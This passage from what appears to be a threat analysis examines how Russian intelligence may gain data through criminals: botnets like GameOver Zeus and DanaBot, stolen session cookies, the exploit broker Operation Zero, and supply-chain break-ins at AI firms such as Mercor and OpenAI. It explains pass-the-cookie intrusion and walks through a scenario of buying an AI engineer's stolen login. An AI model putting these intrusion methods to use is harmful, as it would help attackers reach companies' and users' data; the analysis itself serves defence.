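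Recorded Future's reasoning does not easily explain the case of Alexander Vinnik, who returned to Russia in February 2025. He had pleaded guilty in the United States to laundering billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so by that reasoning he should have been expendable. Russia dropped its own case against him and let him go, though it had jailed Ivanov for similar work a few months earlier. Moscow may have wanted Vinnik for what he knew, or because the return of any citizen is a diplomatic success.

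In January 2026 France released Daniil Kasatkin, a basketball player whom the United States accused of negotiating ransoms for a gang, in exchange for Laurent Vinatier, a French researcher imprisoned in Russia. Kasatkin denied the accusation. Russia seems to be preparing for more such deals. In October it detained a Swedish citizen with future swaps in mind, according to Euronews' *Russia detains Swedish citizen as Moscow eyes future prisoner swaps* (2026). A Russian hacker arrested abroad can therefore hope that his government will trade for him, especially if someone in Moscow considers him valuable.

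### Why a criminal might offer data unasked

A hacker in Russia knows little more than outside analysts about why officials spare one gang and arrest another. He can see that Kovalev is free and that Ivanov went to jail. If he holds foreign data that an intelligence service might want, offering it is a sensible precaution under most explanations of these decisions. It may make him useful, supplement the bribes he already pays, or win him a patron in one agency who can protect him from another.

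A hacker also loses less by offering data than by paying a bribe, because he can give an officer a copy of stolen files and still demand a ransom for them or sell them to someone else. A gang that had broken into an AI company would find customer conversations easier to hand over than model weights.

The hacker takes a risk by revealing himself to an officer, who may then keep asking for more. A small gang that nobody has noticed might do better to stay quiet, but a gang already paying an officer has much less to lose. It could tell him about the files and hand them over at the same meeting, which would complete the third and fourth steps without anyone in the state having ordered the break-in.

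## Spying with criminal malware and stolen logins

Criminals have already infected hundreds of thousands of computers and collected their users' passwords. A Russian intelligence officer can have those computers searched, rent the malware or buy a single login, without waiting for a hacker to offer him stolen files or ordering a gang to attack anyone. The owner of one botnet was probably involved in the spying himself, but people who sell stolen logins may never learn who their customers are.

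### GameOver Zeus: looking for secrets on a bank robber's botnet

Evgeniy Bogachev and his partners used the GameOver Zeus botnet to steal from bank accounts. It ran from September 2011 to May 2014, with about 200,000 infected computers at any one time. In *GameOver ZeuS*, a paper for the Black Hat security conference, Sandee (2015) showed that someone also used the botnet to look for state secrets.

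GameOver Zeus was a collection of up to 27 botnets that shared one network. Each had its own control server and was usually run by a different criminal or group. An operator could use the control panel to send a command to one infected computer or to all those in a particular country. Operators used most of the commands for bank fraud, but on a few of the botnets they searched victims' computers for particular names and words.

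Sandee, who worked for the Dutch security company Fox-IT, counted 106 entries on Georgia and 11 on Turkey. These figures seem to cover only names and contact details, because there are far more than 11 Turkish search terms. The Georgian entries included email addresses at the foreign intelligence service and the interior ministry, and the Turkish ones included addresses at the foreign ministry and a specialised police unit.

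Other searches were for classified documents. The Turkish terms from 2013 combined words such as "secret" with phrases about Russian mercenaries, arms deliveries and Syria. The Ukrainian terms included "top secret", the name of Ukraine's security service and the Ukrainian name of the FSB, apparently to find what Ukrainian officials had written about the FSB. The results would have been of little use for robbing banks, but Sandee thought some searches, about members of the oil exporters' organisation OPEC, probably had an economic purpose.

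Sandee writes that one of the fraud botnets switched to spying on Ukraine after a more pro-Western government took power there, which happened in February 2014. But he dates the Ukrainian search terms to 2013, so some of the searching probably began before the change of government and grew afterwards.

Sources differ on who was behind the searches. Sandee thought Bogachev was quite likely involved, because he had set up the servers and had full access to them. He suggested that this work might have earned Bogachev protection, but called the idea speculation. Computertrends' *GameOver ZeuS criminals spied on Turkey, Georgia, Ukraine and OPEC* went further in covering the conference talk Sandee gave with an FBI agent and another researcher, and reported them as saying that the gang had spied on behalf of Russia. According to Engadget, the New York Times later reported that Russian intelligence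 had "piggybacked" on the botnet, and that there had also been searches in English for "top secret" and "Department of Defense".

"On behalf of Russia" suggests that Bogachev did jobs for an officer, while "piggybacked" suggests that officers used computers he had already infected for his own reasons. The published evidence isn't enough to show which is right. Sandee printed the search terms but none of the documents they turned up, so the terms show what someone was looking for but not what he found.

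An officer with access to the control servers might not have needed access to the victims' computers, because the control panel let operators search what the malware had already recorded. Sandee estimates that the group collected 20 to 30 terabytes of data between 2009 and 2014. Such an archive can hold the passwords of people whom nobody considered interesting at the time. An engineer whose home computer was in such a botnet might join an AI company years later and still use the same password.

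### DanaBot: a separate version for spying

The makers of DanaBot, another criminal malware program, allegedly went further and ran a version for espionage. In May 2025 American prosecutors unsealed charges against 16 people accused of developing and using it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *16 Defendants Federally Charged in Connection with DanaBot Malware Scheme*, DanaBot infected more than 300,000 computers and caused at least $50 million in damage. It could steal stored passwords, record keystrokes and take over banking sessions, and criminals also used it to install ransomware. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that at least 40 customers rented it for $3,000 to $4,000 a month.

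The second version targeted military, diplomatic and government computers. It recorded everything the user did and sent the data to a different server from the one used for fraud. According to the September 2022 indictment, the data the spies took included records of diplomats' financial transactions, their day-to-day correspondence and summaries of one country's dealings with the United States.

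The DanaBot case is better evidence of theft than the search terms from GameOver Zeus, because in 2022 the FBI seized the servers that held the stolen data. Those servers also held passwords belonging to DanaBot's makers, who had infected their own computers, sometimes by accident.

RFE/RL (2025) describes one of the emails that spread the malware. It copied the format of the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe's reports on the fighting in eastern Ukraine. The email contained a short summary, a note that the full report was attached, and a password to open the attachment. A diplomat who followed the conflict might have received genuine reports that looked just like it.

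It is less clear who received the stolen data. The indictment says "unindicted co-conspirators" used the espionage version, and the Justice Department's announcement doesn't mention a Russian intelligence service. RFE/RL does mention one, citing researchers and law enforcement agencies. Lawfare notes that diplomats, police and soldiers are standard targets for state espionage. That is a good reason to think a state was involved, but it doesn't show which one, since DanaBot was for rent.

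CrowdStrike, an American security company that helped the investigators, believes that DanaBot's operators were acting for the Russian government. It cites two attacks just after the invasion of Ukraine. On 2 March 2022 part of the botnet downloaded a program that flooded the Ukrainian defence ministry's webmail server with traffic, and five days later the same part attacked the website of Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council. The attacks suited Russia, but a patriotic DanaBot customer could have launched them without direction from the government.

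The list of countries is more suggestive, because the espionage version's targets included computers in Russia, and hackers who attack Russians usually risk arrest. CrowdStrike has found no public sign that Russia took legal action against DanaBot's makers, and American prosecutors believe that the two main defendants are still in Russia. If the targets in Russia were foreign diplomats, the FSB would have had good reason to tolerate the operation or be its customer.

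One of the two, Artem Kalinkin, worked as an IT engineer for the state-owned energy company Gazprom. His job there is weak evidence of intelligence work, because Gazprom employs so many people.

CrowdStrike acknowledges that outsiders do not know how the data was used. Prosecutors have alleged the break-ins and the theft in some detail, but the public evidence that Russian intelligence obtained the data is mostly inference from the choice of targets.

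DanaBot also reached programmers directly. In October 2021 someone hid it in ua-parser-js, a package on NPM, where programmers download ready-made JavaScript code. Two weeks later the same attacker put it in another package, coa, which had 8.9 million downloads a week. CrowdStrike saw the first of these infections in technology, media, transport and finance companies. These infections were not in the two parts of the botnet that the spies used, and nobody has reported that the spies searched them. But an AI company whose programmers had installed one of these packages would have been relying on the criminals to keep their ordinary crime separate from the spying.

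### Sidoh: spying or a search for leverage?

A weaker claim, made in 2021 by the American security company Analyst1, links the data-stealing program Sidoh to cooperation between Russian intelligence services and ransomware criminals. Sidoh resembles the ransomware Ryuk but did not encrypt files. It searched a victim's documents for certain words and copied the matching files to a server.

Some words on the list concerned military and secret matters, which is why Analyst1 suspected espionage, but others concerned banking. A ransomware gang could have used the same list to find the documents a victim would pay most to keep private, or information worth money on the stock market.

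The resemblance to Ryuk is also ambiguous. Whoever wrote Sidoh had access to Ryuk's code or copied parts of it, which either a criminal or a government programmer could have done. Analyst1 did not publish a stolen document, a message from an officer or any other evidence that stolen material reached the state. Sidoh remains an unconfirmed lead, unlike DanaBot, whose servers the FBI seized.

### Spies on other people's botnets

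An intelligence service that has its own malware may need only a way to get it onto the right computer. Secret Blizzard, a hacking group also known as Turla, has used a criminal botnet to do this. In July 2026, the European Union sanctioned nine people and four organisations linked to Turla's operations, which CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (July 2026)* describes as directed by the FSB.

Microsoft reported in December 2024 that Secret Blizzard had used Amadey, a botnet that criminals normally used to install cryptocurrency miners. In March and April of that year, the group used Amadey to install its own spying tools on computers connected with the Ukrainian military. It first ran a small program to find out whose computer it had reached, and installed more only if the owner was of interest.

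Microsoft could not tell whether the group rented access to the botnet or broke into the criminals' control panel without their knowledge. If it broke in, the criminals were victims too, and information about their contacts in the FSB would not have warned anyone.

In 2025 SocGholish, the network of fake browser updates that Evil Corp had used, delivered malware for RomCom, a group that has mixed crime with espionage. Arctic Wolf, an American security company, published a description of the attack in November. The target was an American engineering firm that had once worked for a city with close ties to Ukraine. After an employee ran the fake update, the attackers checked that the computer belonged to the firm they wanted and delivered RomCom's malware within half an hour. Security software then stopped the attack.

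Arctic Wolf linked the operation to the GRU's Unit 29155 with medium to high confidence. A victim of the fake update could not have known whether the next intruder would be a ransomware gang or a military intelligence service.

Both cases are a problem for companies that rank security alerts by how dangerous the malware seems. Amadey and a fake browser update look like common, minor threats, so a busy security team might clean the computer and close the case. The team would also need to check what else the malware had installed.

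### Why a stolen cookie can replace a login

A buyer of stolen logins may not need malware. A stolen session cookie gets a thief past the password, as the forged cookies did in the Yahoo case. It also gets him past a second proof of identity, such as a code from an employee's phone, because the server checks both only when the employee signs in. After that, the server relies on the cookie, a long string of characters that the browser sends with every request, so that she doesn't have to enter a new code each time she opens a message.

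A thief who copies the cookie into his own browser sends the same string, so he looks to the server like the employee continuing her session. Security specialists call this "pass-the-cookie".

Stolen cookies expire, and a company can cancel them. Some systems tie a session to one device, or require a new login when a request comes from an unfamiliar place. A buyer therefore wants a recent cookie and a connection that seems to come from near the victim.

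### The break-in at the Dutch police

In September 2024 hackers got into a Dutch police account and took officers' work contact details. The Dutch intelligence services AIVD and MIVD blamed a group that nobody had publicly described before and named it Laundry Bear. The services could not determine whether the group had taken anything else, according to the AIVD's *Unknown Russian group behind hacks Dutch targets* (2025).

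Security Affairs reported that the services believe the hackers opened the police address list with a stolen browser cookie, probably bought on a criminal marketplace.

InfoStealers, a website run by the security company Hudson Rock, suggests that the cookie came from a police employee's computer. Hudson Rock's data shows that an infostealer infected the computer on 12 September 2024 and took session cookies for the police's systems and login details for the VPN. The website dates the breach to October, but the Dutch services put it in September. If the Dutch services are right and this infection was the source, the cookie reached a Russian espionage group in less than three weeks.

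The match is plausible but not certain, because a large police force may have had other infected computers that month. Hudson Rock also sells warnings about such infections, so it benefits from publicity about the case.

Microsoft calls the same group Void Blizzard. Microsoft's *New Russia-affiliated actor Void Blizzard targets critical sectors for espionage*, published on the same day as the Dutch findings in May 2025, says with high confidence that the group is linked to Russia and has been active since at least April 2024. Microsoft also judges that the group gets cookies and passwords from criminals.

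The FBI was more careful on this point. In its *Affidavit in Support of Application for Criminal Complaint* (2026), an agent wrote that investigators were still trying to find out how the group had obtained its cookies. The group could have bought them, used malicious links to trick users into giving them up, or captured them with websites whose addresses looked like Microsoft's. The affidavit became public in June 2026, but the agent apparently wrote it before a suspect's arrest in November 2025, so the FBI may have learned more since.

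No one has published a marketplace listing or payment record that ties the group to a particular cookie. The purchase is therefore an inference, though two intelligence services and the company that runs many of the victims' email systems consider it likely.

### What one account gave away

The FBI found that the hackers usually connected through a VPN to an American company that rents out proxies, which are servers that pass on a user's internet traffic. They picked a proxy near the victim so that a firewall blocking foreign connections would let them in. They then sent the stolen cookie to the victim's system, most often Microsoft's Office 365.

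Once inside, they took as much email and as many files as they could, and Microsoft believes they automated the copying. They could also collect shared mailboxes and any colleagues' folders that the compromised user could open, so one stolen login could expose a whole department. In a few cases they read conversations in Teams, Microsoft's chat program. They sometimes used a free tool, AzureHound, to map the organisation's users, roles and applications, which would help them choose the next account to target.

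Laundry Bear's methods were simple, and Microsoft found nothing unusual about them. But the Dutch services said the group succeeded more often than some other Russian groups they had investigated. They attributed this to its speed and use of automation, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft, Dutch security agencies lift veil on Laundry Bear cyber espionage group*.

Besides governments, the group also spied on companies making advanced technology that Russia has trouble getting because of Western sanctions, according to the Dutch services (The Moscow Times, 2025). An AI company or one of its chip suppliers could easily fit that description.

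Besides using stolen cookies, the group tried common passwords on many accounts. In April 2025 it also sent fake invitations to a European defence conference to more than 20 non-governmental organisations. The invitations contained a code that led to a copy of Microsoft's login page, where the hackers could capture the victim's password and the resulting cookie. The group has attacked users of Zimbra, a rival email system, since at least July 2025, according to the NSA's *Russian State-Supported Cyber Actors Conduct Phishing Campaign Targeting Users of Zimbra* (2026). The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian hacker group known as Laundry Bear hacks Zimbra mail servers* (2026) lists defence companies, their subcontractors and IT service providers among the victims.

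### A former FSB officer in an American court

One of the alleged hackers has appeared in court. On 13 March 2025, according to the FBI, a member of the group apparently forgot that he was still connected through the American proxy. While breaking into two victims' systems, he also browsed Reddit and visited pages on what looked like the group's internal network. Investigators traced that network's domain name through cryptocurrency payments to Denis Obrezko, a 36-year-old Russian.

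Police in Thailand arrested Obrezko in November 2025, and Thailand extradited him to the United States the following June. In July he pleaded not guilty to conspiring to commit computer fraud, which carries a sentence of up to ten years in prison. According to the indictment, as summarised by Raymond (2026) in *Russian man pleads not guilty in US cyber espionage case*, Obrezko worked for the FSB from 2012 to 2017, then joined a technology company called Yutek-NN, where he became a deputy director. Prosecutors allege that the company spied at the request of the Russian government.

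If they are right, the state bought stolen logins through a contractor. A criminal selling a cookie would have dealt with someone from a private company, who presumably didn't give his real name or mention his client.

It is unclear which service was the client. Obrezko's career points to the FSB. But according to The Insider, the AIVD noted that the group's methods and targets resembled those of the GRU's APT28. Microsoft found that the group's victims overlapped with those of several Russian groups. A private contractor could have worked for more than one agency. The American, Dutch and allied agencies that warned about the Zimbra attacks in 2026 described the hackers only as "state-supported".

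The indictment also alleges that Obrezko had a file on his phone in which AI had summarised over 13,000 emails, all stolen from members of parliament in an Eastern European country. An intelligence service once needed many translators and analysts to get through that much correspondence. AI now makes it manageable, so it is more worthwhile to steal mailboxes in bulk and decide later what matters.

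The file shows that someone prepared the emails for use, but not who read the summaries. The Void Blizzard case still comes closer to covering all five steps than the botnet cases do. Prosecutors say the hackers worked for the state, so the state did not have to learn of the stolen mail from a criminal and then ask for it.

### An infected laptop at an AI company

A similar purchase against an AI company might go like this:

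1. An engineer uses her own laptop to read her work email. She installs a pirated program with an infostealer hidden in it. The thief behind it rents the infostealer, as customers of one called Lumma Stealer did for $250 to $1,000 a month.
2. The infostealer copies the passwords and cookies from her browser, including those for the company's email, shared documents and code. The thief receives such records from thousands of computers and doesn't read most of them.
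3. He puts her record up for sale on a criminal marketplace. The listing shows her country and the websites for which the record contains logins.
4. A buyer searches the marketplace for the AI company's web address, finds the record and pays in cryptocurrency.
5. He connects through a proxy in the engineer's city, loads her cookie and opens her email.

A criminal who sells stolen logins sees only the buyer's username and payment. He can't tell whether the buyer is a ransomware affiliate, a competitor of the victim, or someone working for a contractor of a Russian intelligence service.

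The criminal in this example broke into a laptop and stole a login. The state saw the login listed for sale, bought it, and then stole the company's data itself. No officer protected the seller or gave him a task, and he need not live in Russia. Knowing which gangs have contacts in the FSB would therefore give the company little help in estimating this risk. Other countries' intelligence services can buy logins from the same market.

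The engineer's cookie might give the buyer internal documents, discussions of unreleased models and some of the code. People also send one another passwords and access keys by email and chat, and a buyer could search for them, as Alexsey Belan did in the Yahoo case. The cookie would probably not be enough to copy the model weights, which a careful company keeps behind further checks.

The plan can fail if the session expires before the buyer finds the record, if the company lets only its own laptops open its systems, or if its security team is watching the marketplace and cancels the session first. Cleaning the infected laptop alone would leave the stolen cookie working. Microsoft advises organisations to change the login details of every account that an infected computer may have accessed.

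Void Blizzard is the best documented example of a Russian group that probably buys stolen logins, but there is no record of it buying any to break into an AI company. Criminals have used infostealers in break-ins at AI companies, but that does not show that a state bought what was stolen. American prosecutors listed a social media network and a cloud software company among Void Blizzard's victims without naming them. The FBI confirmed break-ins at 11 American companies and believed that these were only a fraction of the total, but it did not publish the list, so an AI company could be on it.

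## Operation Zero: stolen hacking tools sold to a Russian broker

Between about 2022 and 2025, Peter Williams, an Australian manager at the American defence company L3Harris, stole at least eight hacking tools that his employer had made for the United States and selected allies. He sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian company that publicly counted the Russian government among its customers. He had written contracts with the company, unlike the criminals who sell stolen logins to strangers. He pleaded guilty, so the sale is much better proved than the FSB's part in the Yahoo case, but it is harder to establish where the tools went next.

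### What Williams sold

Williams led Trenchant, the L3Harris division that deals in spyware and zero-days, according to The Record's *Former Trenchant exec pleads guilty to selling cyber exploits to Russian broker*. An exploit is code or a technique that uses a flaw in a program to break into a device. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that has no patch yet, so even fully updated devices are vulnerable. The Justice Department did not name Williams's employer, but CyberScoop also identified it as Trenchant. L3Harris declined to comment.

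According to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, Williams admitted that he used his access to the company's secure network to take the tools and sent them to the broker in encrypted form. His contracts with the broker provided for a payment when he sold a tool and periodic payments for support.

Prosecutors did not describe this support, but exploits often need it because a software update can stop them from working. The buyer then needs help from someone who understands the code. Williams was therefore probably worth more to the broker while he had his job, which he left in August 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025).

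American agencies give different figures for his earnings. Prosecutors said he sold the tools for "up to $4 million" in cryptocurrency. The US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) puts the payments at $1.3 million, the same sum the court ordered him to forfeit. The broker had probably promised him up to $4 million but paid only $1.3 million, although the Treasury wrote that he had been paid "millions".

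Williams pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets. On 24 February 2026 a federal judge in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He also had to give up a house, cryptocurrency, watches and jewellery.

He admitted costing his employer $35 million. If he received $1.3 million, he earned less than 4% of what the company lost. He could afford to sell the tools cheaply because he had not paid to develop them.

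### How an exploit broker works

The American government imposed sanctions on the buyer, Operation Zero, on the day of the sentencing. Operation Zero is the trading name of Matrix LLC, a St Petersburg company founded in September 2021, according to OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026). Its director and sole owner is Sergey Zelenyuk, who was 27 at the time.

According to the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network*, Operation Zero offers rewards, some worth millions of dollars, for exploits that work against widely used software, including American operating systems and encrypted messaging apps. It resells the exploits without telling the software's makers about the flaws. If the makers knew, they would release patches and the exploits would lose much of their value.

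This arrangement suits an intelligence service because its officers don't have to find a man like Williams and risk approaching him. The broker advertises, and sellers come forward. The broker can also check that the tools work before the service pays for them. Payment in cryptocurrency avoids a bank transfer that American investigators could easily trace. If the police catch the seller, he may be able to identify only the broker. Nothing in Williams's published admissions suggests that he knew who would end up using the tools.

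The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts*, a study of companies that trade in hacking tools, found that the public knows little about the intermediaries in this trade because they do business in private. Citing the same study, Panagiotopoulos (2026) reported in *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* that intermediaries have also enabled sales that export controls would otherwise have prevented.

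Zelenyuk said publicly that he would sell only to customers from non-NATO countries. He also set up a company in Dubai, which the State Department thinks was partly a way around sanctions on Russian bank accounts.

One of the people sanctioned with Zelenyuk was Oleg Kucherov, a Russian whom the Treasury suspects of belonging to the Trickbot gang. The Treasury says he had previously worked with Operation Zero, but it doesn't say what he did there or connect him with Williams's tools. The formal notice by OFAC (2026) lists him for supporting Zelenyuk, not for ransomware. If the Treasury is right about him, at least one person from the ransomware business already knew a broker that sold to the state, so his former colleagues would not have needed a contact in the FSB to find a buyer.

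### Who bought the tools from the broker

The Treasury says Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", whom it does not name. American officials have talked as if the Russian state got the tools. When Williams pleaded guilty, an FBI official said he had given "Russian cyber actors an advantage". Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in Washington, said foreign hackers had "likely used" the exploits against many victims. These statements go beyond the facts Williams admitted, which concern his dealings with the broker.

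The Treasury also says that Zelenyuk tried to sell exploits to "foreign intelligence agencies". This could mean the FSB, which is foreign to the United States, or agencies outside Russia. Zelenyuk expected his Dubai company to do business in Asia and the Middle East.

The legal grounds for the sanctions don't settle whether Operation Zero supported the Russian government. OFAC listed it for harmful cyber activity of a kind that includes stealing trade secrets, and not for supporting the government, whereas the Treasury had listed Evil Corp's leader partly for supporting the FSB. OFAC may have chosen the ground that was easiest to prove.

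A Russian service probably obtained at least some of the tools. Operation Zero openly sold to the Russian government, and exploits built for Western governments would have been among its best products. A Russian service would also have wanted to study them to learn how Western agencies break into phones and computers. But this is an inference from the broker's business, and no public record shows such a sale.

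### The iPhone exploits called Coruna

A week after the sentence, Google's researchers described a set of iPhone exploits that had passed from one group of hackers to another. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), the kit contained 23 exploits and could break into iPhones running versions of Apple's software released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google saw three groups use it in 2025:

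- In February, a customer of a commercial surveillance company used parts of it in a narrowly targeted operation.
- In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group placed it on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of shops and local services.
- At the end of the year, criminals operating from China put it on fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency.

The Ukrainian websites loaded a hidden page from another server. A script on that page identified the visitor's iPhone model and software version and chose a matching exploit. The hackers attacked only selected visitors from one area, whereas the criminals in China attacked visitors from anywhere. The criminals' malware searched notes for phrases such as "bank account" and took data from cryptocurrency wallets.

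Apple fixed one of the flaws in January 2024, about a year and a half before it was used on the Ukrainian websites. The kit still worked on phones whose owners had not installed the update, so a stolen exploit can remain useful long after it stops being a zero-day.

Several clues suggest that a government contractor built the kit. Its developers wrote extensive notes in native English. The kit's kernel exploits attack the core of the phone's operating system. Kaspersky (2026), the Russian security company, found that their author also wrote the kernel exploits used in Operation Triangulation, an espionage campaign it uncovered in 2023. iVerify, a phone security company, thought the kit might have begun as an American government framework, according to TechRadar's *iPhones targeted by 'new and powerful' malware*.

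Coruna may be connected to Williams. He sold tools made for the American government to a Russian broker, and a suspected Russian group then used Coruna, a kit that looks American. Notes published by cybersecpods for a podcast interview with iVerify's Matthias Frielingsdorf mention a "gut feeling" that the two cases are linked.

Other explanations are plausible. The surveillance company's customer was using the exploits before Google saw the suspected Russian group use them, and someone could have leaked or resold them from there. Hackers can also collect exploits from live attacks, as Google did, but this explains the criminals' copy less well. They once accidentally used a debugging version that contained the developers' own code names, so they had probably obtained the original kit, directly or through others.

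Google calls the route "unclear" and mentions neither Williams nor Operation Zero. American officials have not said publicly whether any of the eight stolen tools attacked iPhones. The links in the story therefore differ greatly in strength:

| Link | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Williams stole the tools and sold them to a Russian broker | Proved | His guilty plea |
| The broker was Operation Zero, which resold them | Stated officially | Treasury announcement, with no evidence published |
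| The Russian state obtained them | Inferred | The broker's advertised customers |
| Hackers used them against victims | "Likely", according to a prosecutor | No victim named |
| Russian spies used Coruna in Ukraine | Attacks observed, Russian identity suspected | Google's research |
| Coruna contains tools that Williams sold | Speculation | Timing and apparent American origin |

Of the five steps, the theft is certain. The state probably knows about the tools and has them, but neither is proved, and it is uncertain whether the state has used them.

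### Could someone sell an AI company's secrets this way?

Some of an AI company's secrets resemble what Williams sold. A description of a training method, or the code for an important part of it, may fit in a small file and is worth most while competitors don't have it. Engineers need this material for their work, so defences against outsiders won't stop an engineer from copying it. Trenchant made secret tools for governments, yet its own manager stole from it for about three years.

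AI companies have already dealt with suspected insiders. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI said it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). The criminal complaint did not give a purpose for the recordings, and officials did not allege a link with Russia. A recording of a meeting can reveal research plans, and software that monitors for unusual downloads would not detect it.

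An AI company's files would be harder to sell than exploits, though. A broker can test an exploit on a phone, and the customer can use it immediately. A buyer of model weights needs suitable chips and engineers to use them, and a buyer of a training method may have to run expensive experiments to find out whether it works. None of the American announcements about Operation Zero mentions an offer for weights or training methods. Without such an offer, a thief would have to find his own customer, who might be an undercover FBI agent.

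An AI company also has fewer options after a theft than an exploit seller does. A seller that learns which of its exploits were stolen can warn the makers of the affected software, whose patches will gradually make the stolen copies useless, though they would also ruin the exploits for the seller's own customers. No patch can disable stolen model weights, which lose their value only as better models appear.

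The case also provides little evidence about how well a gang could steal such files, because Williams already had access to the network. But a broker may not care how a seller got the material. A gang that had broken into an AI company could answer the same kind of advertisement if it had something the broker wanted.

The Treasury says that Operation Zero tried to develop ways to extract personal and other sensitive data that people upload to AI applications such as large language models. It's not clear whether Zelenyuk meant to attack AI companies' servers or their users' devices, or whether he succeeded, but he evidently expected to find customers for this data.

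Some AI companies may also hold details of unpatched software flaws, which are what the broker usually trades in. A company will have some if it uses its models to search other people's software for flaws. An insider or a gang could offer these details to a broker like Operation Zero, and the buyer would not need to run an AI model to use them.

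## Criminal break-ins at AI companies and their suppliers

In the spring of 2026, criminals with no inside access got into AI companies by tampering with free software that the companies' programmers download. They took credentials from OpenAI and published malicious software under the French AI company Mistral's name. They may also have taken about four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to several leading AI companies.

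The best documented of these cases do not point to Russia. Police have charged two young men in Western Australia. One of their group's partners, the ransomware business Vect, may have Russian-speaking operators, but it is not known to have taken part in the break-ins at these three companies.

### From a security scanner to Mercor

Mercor, a San Francisco company valued at $10 billion, recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce material for training AI models. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The attack that reached it began with another company's product. Sophos' *Vect and TeamPCP partner for ransomware campaigns* and Otto (2026), in *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*, describe the sequence:

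1. In late February 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP stole a login from the development systems of Trivy, a free program that checks software for security flaws. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, changed its credentials but missed some.
2. On 19 March TeamPCP used its remaining access to publish a poisoned version of Trivy through the official channels. It went on scanning as usual while it copied passwords and cloud keys.
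3. The stolen credentials probably included those needed to publish LiteLLM, another free program. On 24 March TeamPCP released two poisoned versions of it.
4. These versions copied passwords and keys from the companies that installed them. Mercor confirmed that the attack had affected it.

Trivy was a useful target because many companies run it automatically whenever they build software, on systems that hold important passwords. LiteLLM was useful for gaining access to AI services in particular, because it passes an application's requests to models from different companies and usually needs a key for each company.

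LiteLLM has about 96 million downloads a month, so even a short attack could reach many companies. Sophos found that the poisoned versions were available for about three hours. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives 40 minutes and dates the attack to 27 March. Sophos says TeamPCP poisoned a different package that day, so the two attacks may have been confused.

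Estimates of the damage vary too. The security company CloudSEK found that the LiteLLM attack collected keys and other secrets from more than 2,500 organisations (Krebs, 2026, *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*). Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected. A small group could hardly break into so many organisations by itself, and Sophos saw TeamPCP recruiting ransom negotiators soon after the attack on Trivy.

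### What Lapsus$ offered for sale

The extortion group Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor and put the data up for auction on criminal forums. The Next Web, drawing on court filings and the hackers' claims, lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The data may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people.

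Lapsus$ also published samples that appeared to include workplace chat messages from Slack, records from Mercor's internal ticketing system, and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest that someone had extensive access to Mercor's systems, but they aren't enough to confirm the total.

Mercor confirmed the security breach and hired outside investigators. It did not answer Nolan's specific questions about Lapsus$'s claims, and it was unclear how the group had got the data. A key stolen through LiteLLM may have opened Mercor's cloud storage, but this is a guess. Lapsus$ may not have carried out the theft. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* says the evidence points to TeamPCP, despite the claims made in Lapsus$'s name.

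Lapsus$'s claim that four terabytes came from Mercor alone is also hard to reconcile with Australian police's estimate that TeamPCP's whole campaign led to the theft of at least 300 gigabytes, less than a tenth as much. The police figure matches Sophos's estimate of the compressed data taken during the campaign, so it may exclude what other criminals later took with the stolen keys. Or Lapsus$ may have exaggerated to attract buyers.

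The worst possible loss for AI companies was information about how they train their models. Mercor's customers have to explain what kinds of problems they want from its experts and how to judge the answers. Those instructions show which abilities a customer is trying to improve and how. The Next Web warned that the thieves might have obtained AI companies' criteria for selecting data, their labelling rules and their training strategies.

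None of the three categories in the breakdown is customers' training data, though. The source code could include some of that data, and the Slack messages could include discussions of customers' projects. But the fear that the labs had lost their secrets arose mainly because Mercor supplied several of them, and nobody has published a stolen training method.

### How Mercor's customers reacted

Meta stopped all work with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated, according to two sources in Wired's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach Puts AI Industry Secrets* (2026). Meta made no public statement. OpenAI said it was investigating but did not pause its projects.

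Anthropic had not commented publicly by early April, but The Next Web reported that the breach had triggered an investigation at the company. GRC Report wrote that Anthropic was reviewing what it might have lost. Google was apparently assessing the breach as well.

These reactions are weak evidence of what the thieves took. A customer that doesn't know what its supplier has lost has good reason to stop sending it more data. Meta may also have been more cautious than OpenAI, or may have shared more with Mercor.

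On 1 April a woman in Hawaii filed a class action against Mercor in California on behalf of more than 40,000 people whose records it held, alleging that poor security had exposed them to identity theft. Even if no lab lost a training method, a buyer of these records could learn who had worked for Mercor and find copies of their identity documents. Some of those people may also work for other companies that spies or thieves would want to break into.

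### OpenAI: two employee devices and the signing certificates

In May 2026 a similar attack reached OpenAI itself. Hackers had put malware into TanStack, a widely used open-source library, as part of a campaign known as Mini Shai-Hulud. The malware was a worm that stole programmers' credentials and used them to publish malicious versions of the software those programmers maintained, which then infected other programmers.

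According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware infected two employees' devices and from there got into a limited number of internal source code repositories. OpenAI said the attackers took "limited credential material" from the repositories but no other information or code. It found no evidence that they had accessed user data, compromised its intellectual property or altered its software.

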